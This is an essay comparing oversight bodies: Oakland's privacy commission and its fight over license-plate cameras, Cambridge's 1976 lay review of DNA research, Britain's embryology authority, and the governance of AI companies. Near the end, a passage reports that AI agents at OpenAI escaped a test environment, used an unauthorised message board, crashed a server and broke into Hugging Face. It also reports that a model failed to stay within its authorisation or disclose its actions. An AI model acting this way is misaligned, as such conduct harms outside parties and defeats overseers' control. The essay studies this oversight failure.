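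By then Hofer and another commissioner, Sean Everhart, had resigned. Local News Matters reports that they objected to a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the council and the commission. The commission had recently opposed the plan, though two of the six members who voted had not joined the majority. In November Hofer sued the city again, this time over the sharing of camera data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

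### The arguments over the cameras

The police argued that they were short of officers and that the cameras were working. Oakland had 509 sworn officers, while a study released by the council had recommended at least 877. Carjackings had fallen from 40 a month before July 2024 to 24 a month afterwards, and homicides had fallen from 104 in 2023 to 55 in 2025. Flock claimed that its cameras had helped raise the share of violent crimes solved by police by 11 per cent. The Bay Area Council, a business group that supported the contract, complained of "more than a year of public review and hurdles".

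These figures do not show how much the cameras achieved, because other things changed as well. Part of the decline may be due to Ceasefire, an Oakland programme that offers help to people involved in violence. Arrests are more direct evidence. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the council that the cameras had led to 98 arrests since July 2024. He seems to have understated the total, since the department's later annual report counts 98 arrests in the second half of 2024 alone and another 162 in 2025. These totals do not show how many suspects the police would have caught without the cameras. A man whose son was killed in Oakland told the committee that Flock's cameras might have identified the killer.

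Opponents worried mainly about who else could search the data. Oakland shares it with about 80 other California agencies, though state and city law bar the police from giving it to federal agencies. In July 2025 a local news organisation reported that someone had used Oakland's data to answer requests from the FBI and ICE. Urquiza called the report misleading or false. He said a Highway Patrol officer with lawful access had run the searches, broken state law by doing so and been disciplined. His answer clears Oakland's officers but confirms the critics' main point that the city cannot control what other agencies do with its data.

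Critics also distrusted Flock. Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) reports that Mountain View, another city in the region, ended its contract with the company after an audit found that federal agencies could access its data without the police department's knowledge. In Oakland, Urquiza promised that the contract would end automatically if Flock signed a data-sharing agreement with a federal agency. That promise would not help if the police department didn't know about the access, as in Mountain View.

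Some of the opposition's claims were exaggerated. Under the proposal, private camera owners could choose whether to share their feeds, but a coalition letter published by the ACLU of Northern California warned that FlockOS would "tap into every private security camera".

### Who should have the last word

There is a good case for leaving the decision to the council, because its members answer to voters and have to weigh privacy against police staffing, the budget and the fear of crime. Ken Houston, who voted for the plan both times, said that business owners and residents in every part of his district wanted the cameras. If four volunteers could have stopped the contract, those residents could not have voted them out.

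But elections protect some people better than others. Immigrants without citizenship and drivers from other cities appear in the database but cannot vote in Oakland. Few residents choose council members based on their views on data sharing. The commission gives these interests a hearing they might not otherwise get, and the ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's advice before it decides.

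Seven of the eight council members voted for the contract, so requiring a larger majority to overrule the commission would not have changed the outcome. Only a veto, which some lay-majority bodies in genetics have held, would have stopped it. In 2021 Hofer said he did not think Oakland's model could work at all without an inspector general, a full-time official with access to the data who would work on the commission's behalf. His main complaint was that the commission could not check what the police told it, and a veto would not have solved that.

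### Five members in June 2026

The resignations left five of the seven members listed in September 2025, exactly enough for a quorum. The Berkeley Scanner's *Police oversight board members resign* (2026) reports similar departures in neighboring Berkeley, where two experienced members left the advisory police board in January over policy "rollbacks", trouble getting records and reversed misconduct findings. Only four of the board's nine seats were then filled. Resigning in protest draws attention to a problem, but it also removes the members most likely to notice later problems.

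By April 2026, new appointments had brought Oakland's commission back to seven members, and it was still changing police proposals. The police department wanted to replace CrimeTracer, a tool for searching several police databases at once. The commission approved the annual report but removed the request for a new supplier, and advised that any replacement must follow the existing policy. Lou Katz cast the only vote against.

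In June, Katz and Don Wang were no longer listed as members, and the commission was down to five again. All five attended the 4 June meeting, where they endorsed six annual reports and passed every motion 5–0, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July. The minutes record no discussion of four of the reports, though one of these concerned equipment that the police had not used that year. The unanimous votes may simply mean that the members were satisfied, but the commission could not have voted if any of the five had been absent.

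The report on license plate readers in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June deserved more questions than the minutes record. The cameras made 638.7 million reads in 2025, almost four million for every arrest. The police say in one passage that they recovered 174 vehicles with the cameras' help, but a table gives a total of 25, and the report does not explain the difference.

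The department had also audited a sample of 500 of its own searches. After setting aside four that the software had generated, it found that 98 per cent of the rest included a case number and all named a type of crime. The second result means little, because officers have to choose a crime from a menu before they can search. The audit checked that officers had filled in the form but did not test whether they had a good reason to search.

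The report is even weaker on searches by other agencies. Once an agency signs a form promising to search only when it has a right and a need to know, the police treat all its later searches as compliant. The police also reported that they knew of no violations, even though four of the five unanswered public records requests asked for audits of the camera network.

The commission found that the benefits of the plate readers outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. It also backed a revised policy that permitted more types of searches, including those for illegal dumping, and asked the police to report on how well expanded data sharing with other city offices worked. The commission gave this favourable advice a month before it was due to hear allegations, which may prove false, that two intelligence-sharing centres had gained access to Flock data in violation of state law. A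 report on those allegations was the main item on its agenda for 2 July.

The City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* went to the Public Safety Committee on 14 July. In written comments on the reports, many residents objected to the longer list of permitted searches and asked the council to end the contract.

### What the review changed and what it could not reach

The commission lost the vote on Flock, but the police did not get the plan they had first proposed. Besides the audits, the council asked for limits that the department later wrote into its plate-reader policy. The revised policy bans using the data for immigration enforcement and for cases against people seeking abortions or gender-affirming care, and it requires two approvals before a new agency gains access. The council also approved financial penalties for unauthorised disclosure, which the City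 of Berkeley (2026) used as a model for its own contract. The commission was not solely responsible for these changes, since campaigners and two council members also pressed for safeguards. But the ordinance gave them a published policy to criticise and several months to do so.

In April 2026, four months after the council's vote, the police were still sending the new sharing agreement, with its safeguards, to agencies that could already search the data.

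The ordinance is least useful against people outside the city government. It binds Oakland's departments but not the Highway Patrol, which owned the cameras when one of its officers ran the disputed searches. A court can order another agency to delete unlawfully shared data only as far as other laws permit, and a federal agency may already have acted on the data by then.

The weaknesses inside the city government would be easier to fix. An invented amendment might read:

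> If a seat has been vacant for sixty days, the remaining commissioners may fill it until the appointing official does so. The commission's ninety-day period does not run while it lacks a quorum or while a department has failed to supply a document that this chapter requires. The City Auditor must check a sample of searches each year, including searches by outside agencies.

Officials would then no longer benefit from an empty seat or a missing report. Limiting the pause to documents the ordinance already requires would keep commissioners from delaying a purchase with repeated requests. The council would have to fund the auditor every year.

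## Lay people over genetics: Cambridge's review board and Britain's embryology authority

Oakland's privacy commissioners advised against a camera contract, but the city council approved it anyway. Two bodies in genetics have given laypeople more power. In 1976 a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied whether a type of genetic experiment was safe enough for their city, and the experiments had to wait for the panel's report. In Britain, laypeople must hold most of the seats on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research.

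### A laboratory at Harvard

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms and often inserts the result into bacteria, which copy it. In the mid-1970s some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued safety guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory.

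The Cambridge City Council held its first public hearing on the day the guidelines came out. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban the research. In MIT's recording of the hearings, *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells the Harvard delegation to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room, including himself, are laypeople.

The council held a second hearing on 7 July and voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

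### How the city manager chose the board

Sullivan explained his choices in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had suggested combining supporters and opponents of the research with a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of biologists, but scientists were the ones arguing about the danger, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not taken a side. He also saw a problem in letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

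Sullivan chose Cambridge residents "from different walks of life". The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* reports that he called all nine laymen. They included a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. But the city's health commissioner chaired the board, and its other members included a doctor certified in infectious diseases and a public health nurse. Cambridge Day, which counts only seven members, says none had experience of biological research.

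The board had few formal powers. It could ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and for reports from their safety committees, but Sullivan's letter did not say what would happen if they refused. The board needed Sullivan's approval to hire consultants, and it reported to the health commissioner, who was also its chairman.

The moratorium made up for much of this. Harvard and MIT could not start the disputed experiments until the city decided, so they had good reason to answer the board's questions. Oakland's police had no such incentive, because their plate readers kept running while the privacy commission waited two years for audit records.

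### Four months of study

The board had two months to report but took more than four, and the council extended the moratorium by another three months. According to Cambridge Day, the members met twice a week and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would. At that rate they would have held more than thirty sessions.

Hearing rival experts helps people judge a subject they do not know. Biologists who opposed the research had reason to point out gaps in its supporters' case, and the supporters could do the same to them, so the board's members did not have to find every flaw themselves. But lay people may also be won over by the better speaker. Cambridge Day says the scientists in favour made the more polished argument, although it adds that the existing data supported them.

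On 21 December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. According to *One city's concern*, a February 1977 newspaper report in Papers Past, the members had concluded that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known. They therefore had to judge how much uncertainty the city should accept, and on what terms.

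### What the city put into law

The council turned the recommendations into the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Besides the NIH guidelines, it required laboratories to:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff;
- include a technician on the institution's own safety committee, along with a community member who had no ties to the institution and whom the city's Health Policy Board had approved;
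- use, in P3 experiments, organisms that the NIH had certified as unlikely to survive outside the laboratory;
- check that the organisms were pure strains and test whether they resisted common antibiotics;
- try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, for example in their intestines;
- investigate any unusual illness among workers and report it to the health commissioner.

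Vellucci fought for a ban until the end, but The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he voted for the ordinance. It passed nine to none on 7 February 1977, seven months after the council had split almost evenly over a temporary pause.

The ordinance also created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposed experiment and visit laboratories. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory. The ordinance banned all experiments in the city that needed more containment than the new P3 standard.

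The ordinance followed the NIH guidelines, including later amendments, so the federal government could have weakened the city's protection without a vote in Cambridge. One clause therefore required the committee to approve an experiment in advance if the NIH had moved it to a lower containment level than the one set in June 1976.

The drafters were less careful about who would sit on the committee, and they reserved no seat for a layperson. The members were the health commissioner, the head of the Health Policy Board or another of its members, and at least three people chosen by the city manager.

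The review board's knowledge was also hard to preserve. Three of its members advised the new committee in December 1977 (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). By 1980 some people were calling for strict rules on commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA. The council had to revive the review board, which had been dormant for three years (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

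### How scientists judged the result

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides, both said the panel had impressed them. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quotes Wald as saying the panel had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Other scientists were alarmed that a city had intervened at all. The Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978) describes them as shocked into defending academic freedom against what they saw as an infringement.

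Later writers have mostly admired the board. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, by Botelho (2019), presents the Cambridge dispute as an alternative to the better-known Asilomar conference of 1975, where critics say scientists regulated themselves behind closed doors. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of interviews with people involved in the debate, argues that a myth has grown up around Cambridge. It quotes the writer Rae Goodell, who said that people considered the process democratic and the outcome reasonable.

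The outcome probably helped the board's reputation, because the research continued, as most of the scientists involved wanted. If the residents had recommended a ban, fewer professors would have praised their sober judgement, and the council might not have followed their advice so readily.

### A lay majority written into statute

The HFEA's power comes from a statute, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, rather than a temporary pause. The Act makes it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. No licence may allow anyone to keep an embryo for more than 14 days, according to RRM Academy's summary, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*.

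Schedule 1 to the Act, headed *The Authority*, bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair:

- anyone who "is, or has been, a medical practitioner" on the official register;
- anyone who has ever been "concerned with keeping or using gametes or embryos" in a laboratory or clinic (gametes are eggs and sperm);
- anyone who has been "directly concerned with commissioning or funding any research" of that kind, or who actively helped to decide on it.

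Among the remaining members, "at least one-third but fewer than half" must come from these groups, including at least one doctor and one person who has worked with embryos or gametes. The HFEA had 14 members in May 2026. That means four or five professionals among the twelve members other than the chair and deputy, and nine or ten lay members in all.

The minimum number of expert members matters as much as the maximum. It prevents a minister from filling the HFEA with people who know nothing about fertility treatment, and it ensures that lay members have colleagues who can tell them when a clinic's claim sounds wrong.

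The rule sorts people by occupation, with some odd results. A retired eye surgeon counts as a professional, while a lawyer or consultant who has earned a living from fertility clinics probably does not. *The human tissue authority*, the schedule for a sister body, requires that at least half of that body's members have never had "a professional interest" in the activities it regulates. This wording would probably exclude the consultant from that half, and it might let the surgeon count as lay.

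In *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, written soon after the 1990 Act passed, Montgomery called the Act English law's first attempt at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable. He expected other fields to copy its licensing authority if it succeeded. The design of the Human Tissue Authority, which dates from 2004, bears out his prediction.

### The minister's hold over the members

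The health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA for up to three years and may reappoint them. The secretary may remove a member who has missed meetings for six months without permission, or who is "unable or unfit" to do the job. The Act does not define "unfit" or require an independent hearing. The secretary may also suspend members for six months while considering whether to remove them, and may extend the suspension after a review.

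These are grounds for removal for cause, but the minister decides whether they apply. A member could ask a court to review a dismissal. However, a minister who dislikes a member's decisions can more easily wait for the three-year term to end. The health department's framework agreement of July 2026 (DHSC, 2026) requires the chair to assess members in depth before any reappointment and to seek the views of HFEA employees and department officials. A lay member who often challenges the staff or the department may therefore need favourable views from both to be reappointed.

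Under the agreement, the minister also controls the HFEA's funding, approves its business plan and can veto its choice of chief executive. If the HFEA and the department cannot settle a dispute, a member of the department's own board may mediate, in consultation with the minister.

Under Schedule 1, vacancies do not invalidate the HFEA's proceedings, so a minister could not use empty seats to overturn licences it had already granted. A decision on a licence has no effect if a member with an interest in that licence takes part, unless the HFEA has made an exception for such cases. The Act also says that a defect in a member's appointment does not invalidate a decision. If a minister appointed too many doctors, opponents would have to challenge the appointments themselves, as they could not use the defect to overturn licences.

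### Who decides on a licence

The lay majority applies to the HFEA as a whole, but its members do not decide every case together. A Licence Committee handles research projects, a Statutory Approvals Committee decides which genetic conditions clinics may test embryos for, and senior staff on an Executive Licensing Panel deal with most routine business. In May 2026 the members voted unanimously to send the panel another class of straightforward applications, according to minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026).

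The same papers show that the Licence Committee approved all six research applications before it on 7 May. The staff panel dealt with 19 items at its next three meetings and refused none. The committees may approve whatever they receive, or applicants may correct their plans before a decision. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Licence Committee had earlier postponed two of the six research applications to get more information, and it licensed the two new projects for one year, while the renewals got three.

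### The embryo-testing decision of May 2026

The members kept for themselves the more difficult question of which genetic test results clinics could use when choosing an embryo. British law allows clinics to test embryos only for listed purposes, including serious genetic conditions that the HFEA has approved. Laboratories used to look for one condition at a time, but they can now read so much of an embryo's DNA that a test for one disease may also reveal many others.

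Staff set out several options, and the members thought a ban on using any additional results was too restrictive. Testing for every approved condition would have been hard to reconcile with informed consent, because patients would need counselling about each of more than 2,000 conditions. The members agreed in principle that clinics could use results for some other approved conditions. One member argued that clinics should not look for diseases unless the parents were known to carry a risk.

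The HFEA also confirmed at the meeting that patients may not choose embryos by polygenic scores, which estimate the odds of a trait or disease from many genes at once. It considers it unlawful even to have the analysis done abroad and use the results in a British clinic. It decided to state publicly that embryo data with no lawful use in treatment does not count as the patient's personal data, so patients have no automatic right to it. Parents who want that information could reasonably object that a public body has decided what they may know about their own embryos.

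Eight lay members and four professionals attended, so the lay members could have decided the matter alone, while the professionals would have needed at least three lay votes for a majority. The minutes don't record a split between the two groups, so they don't show that the lay majority changed the result. The members did, however, insist on seeing the guidance before clinics received it, and they asked staff to consult the National Screening Committee about which conditions to include.

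Final approval of the guidance went to three members, two of whom chair the HFEA's committees on testing approvals and scientific advances. This is a sensible way to finish a technical document, but it means that the limits on "some other conditions", which several members had worried about, will depend heavily on a few people with specialist roles.

### Reform that depends on Parliament

The HFEA can refuse a licence, but it cannot change the law it works under. It has been asking for reform, and its chair was preparing to discuss its proposals with the responsible minister in March 2025, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, did not mention the proposals. The chair told members this was disappointing.

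The House of Lords debated the regulation of fertility treatment on 4 June 2026 at the request of Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* reports that much of the debate was about "add-ons", extra treatments that clinics sell, often without good evidence that they work. The HFEA rates add-ons on a five-point scale but has little power to stop clinics from selling them, since the 1990 Act contains no explicit principle of patient protection. About 70 per cent of the more than 52,000 people who have IVF each year pay for it privately.

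Parliament also decides whether to change the 14-day limit on embryo research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, has been reviewing the limit and was due to report in autumn 2026. It invited members of the public to try out and discuss different ways of governing the research, as its *Public dialogue* describes. Britain therefore uses temporary lay groups as well as the permanent lay majority on its embryology authority.

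### One question or a permanent job

The Cambridge board could spend four months on one problem, while HFEA members have to cover clinics, research, genetic testing, donor records and the organisation's accounts. Their July 2026 meeting was scheduled for less than three hours, with no more than thirty minutes for any item. But members can serve for years, so when a subject such as embryo testing comes up again, they will know what the HFEA decided before.

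Permanent members depend more on staff. In Cambridge, the rival scientists set out the choices, whereas the HFEA's staff usually write the options, explain their advantages and draft the guidance that follows. The staff could easily leave out an option they dislike. This risk is smaller because professional members can propose what the staff have missed, and the committee that approves genetic tests also hears from an independent expert reviewer and a patients' organisation.

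A temporary panel has little time to form close ties with the industry it regulates. The greater danger in Cambridge was that one official chose all the members and could have picked people likely to give the answer he wanted. The HFEA has more reason to worry about long familiarity with clinics, whose fees help to pay for it. In 2026 its chair took a 97 per cent satisfaction rate at an event for the sector as a sign of a "strong and trusted relationship", but the figure could equally worry someone who fears that the regulator has grown too close to the clinics. However, the HFEA also carried out 11 extra inspections in 2025–26 because of complaints, whistleblowers or other concerns.

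Sullivan's letter gave the Cambridge members no fixed term and did not say who could dismiss them. This mattered little because the board would soon finish its work and nobody could threaten its members with losing a second term. In a permanent body, it would be a serious omission. The HFEA has written rules, but they make its members depend on a minister for reappointment every three years.

### Can laypeople judge technical questions?

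Scientists have good reason to doubt that a few months of evening meetings can replace years of training. The conditions the Cambridge board set are better evidence of what its members learned than its decision to let the research continue, since a panel that understood nothing and sided with the most confident professors would have made the same decision. Members who had simply deferred to Harvard would have been unlikely to ask for antibiotic-resistance tests or checks on workers' intestines. Wald, who had opposed the research, also thought the members had learned the subject well.

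The objection also assumes that the disputed questions were mainly technical. Biologists could estimate how likely a bacterium was to survive outside a laboratory, but their training did not equip them to judge how much risk the neighbours should bear. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* adds that scientists had careers and reputations at stake in rapid progress, so they might differ from other people on what risk was acceptable. Similarly, a geneticist can tell the HFEA how accurately a test detects a disease, but whether clinics should look for diseases that nobody asked about is partly a moral question.

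Lay members are weakest at noticing what experts have left out. Because treatments have improved, the HFEA is now checking whether the more than 2,000 conditions on its list are still serious enough to justify testing. It has brought in expert reviewers, and a lay member with no medical training could hardly do the work alone. If every reviewer overlooked a new treatment, the lay majority would probably approve the mistake. A second group of experts with reason to disagree, like the one the Cambridge board had, would be more likely to catch it than additional lay members would.

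## AI companies: OpenAI's board, Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Parliament gave the HFEA the power to refuse licences, and clinics cannot take that power away. AI companies have mostly designed their own checks, using bylaws, special shares and trusts. The best-known test of such a check came in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

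### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power it needed, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary could earn a capped return but had no vote on who ran it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

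The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and, on paper, could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, at will by majority vote. The nonprofit had no members or shareholders, so the directors also chose and removed one another.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the board's chair and OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority.

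### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, these four told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him. In a public statement, they accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

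On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to the staff that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or any problem with OpenAI's finances, safety or security. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and talks began.

Altman came to the office on Sunday with a visitor's badge to negotiate. By then Murati wanted him back too. The talks failed, and late that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Around midnight Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would join his company to lead a new AI research team.

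By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and they said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal three days after it.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. The new board kept D'Angelo and added Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

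### What the directors said later

The fullest public explanation came in May 2024, too late to help the board, when Toner said in a podcast interview that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he disagreed strongly with her recollection.

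More evidence emerged when Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. In an earlier deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had prepared for the outside directors. Much of its evidence came from Murati, whom the board then chose as Altman's replacement.

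Toner told the jury OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Piedmont Exedra reports that a director who had voted for the dismissal was one of three witnesses who suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the affair, reached a different view of the motive. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the cause was a loss of trust, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They criticised the directors for acting hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to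 respond. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so they had reason to welcome a finding that kept him in place. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because part-time directors learn about safety mainly from the chief executive. If they stop believing him, they have a safety problem even if they cannot identify an unsafe product.

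### Why a valid power failed

The board reinstated Altman because it could not keep the company running without him, and its own choices had made this more likely. Nobody showed that the dismissal was unlawful, and no court reversed it.

OpenAI's board published no grounds for dismissing Sam Altman that anyone could assess. Like the OPCW's member states when they dismissed José Bustani, the directors cited a loss of confidence. That is legally enough for an at-will dismissal, but it gave hundreds of employees no reason to side with people they hardly knew against a leader many of them admired. In his memo, Lightcap then ruled out the explanations that might have persuaded them. If the directors had published the incidents that Toner described six months later, they would have had a case to make, though some employees would probably still have signed the letter.

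OpenAI's directors had no successor to Altman who would stand by their decision to remove him. Murati had supplied evidence against him but supported his return within two days. Shear took the job without having seen the case against Altman.

Toner said the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he suspected their plans. They therefore could not consult the staff, warn Microsoft or search openly for a replacement. Suspending Altman on full pay during an outside inquiry would have eased this problem, but the bylaws did not require it.

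Most of OpenAI's value also lay in employees who could resign, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them together. Many employees had money at stake too, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft helped to reverse the dismissal at OpenAI, whereas the largest contributor to the OPCW had wanted the dismissal there and got it.

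The directors could still have refused to give in. According to press accounts, Toner told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her remark was less reckless than it sounded, since the board's duty was to humanity and not to the business. But destroying OpenAI would not have slowed the technology down, because its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had the power to dismiss anyone.

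### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company and holds special Class N shares that let it elect the company's directors.

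The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return for his not objecting. The main terms on control are these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
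- The committee can require precautions, including a halt to the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is needed, the Foundation decides.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of its own power to appoint directors.

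Delaware's conditions are similar. They require that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors not sit on the company's board, and the committee's chair counts as one of them (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, which leaves room for someone else to have that power too. The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares at any time, and the Foundation would lose most of its rights by doing so. The attorney general would get notice of many such changes, with three weeks to go to court before they take effect, but would have no veto. Under the memorandum, disputes go to San Francisco's Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In 2020, pressure from the attorney general's office probably did more than the Empowered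 Community to stop the sale of .org.

The greatest weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board. Directors voting to replace that board would be voting on their own seats, and on most other questions they would be supervising themselves. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance officer helps provide.

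Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employees helped to organise, considered the outcome contrary to the nonprofit's mission but much better than the original plan (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). In a September update on OpenAI's compliance, the group noted that the company had appointed two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. With the deadline a month away, OpenAI had not named a second director who would serve only the Foundation.

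### Has the safety committee stopped a release?

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed some models. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. This is better evidence of a real power than exists for most unused powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and they want companies to publish a named decision-maker, a date and a number. Kolter named the decision-maker and gave the number of formal requests, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

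OpenAI's larger interruptions came later in 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. It paused training again in late September, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, says the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

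No public evidence shows that the committee ordered any of these steps, though it may have done so privately. Managers may also have acted because they expected the committee to object. But the attack on Hugging Face and the threat of regulation gave them strong reasons to act anyway, and Jain spoke for the company's management, not for the committee.

The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed cyber testing three days later. The company has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

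The agents did all this inside OpenAI before any release, so the committee's best-known power, to halt releases, would not have helped. Its wider remit covers "model development and deployment", and the memorandum promises it a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. That right might extend to a risky internal test, but the contract that defines it is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether managers needed the committee's approval before restarting the tests.

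Even with a clear right, the committee would struggle to keep up with events that move this fast. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff assigned to oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. The memorandum lets the Foundation demand the staff it needs and gives it the final decision in a dispute. If the committee has no investigators, it is probably because the Foundation's directors have not asked for them. Oakland's privacy commissioners had no right to demand staff, and one of their main complaints was that they lacked an investigator.

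### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted someone other than investors to choose a majority of the directors, and in 2023 they gave this power to a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company. Each trustee serves a one-year term, but the other trustees, not the chief executive, decide whether to reappoint them.

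Anthropic's trust gained its seats in stages and now elects four of the seven directors, whom it can also remove. It cannot itself halt a model's release or dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to persuade or replace the four directors, who would then have to overrule the managers. OpenAI's committee can act more directly, but Anthropic's trustees have the advantage of not sitting on the board they are judging.

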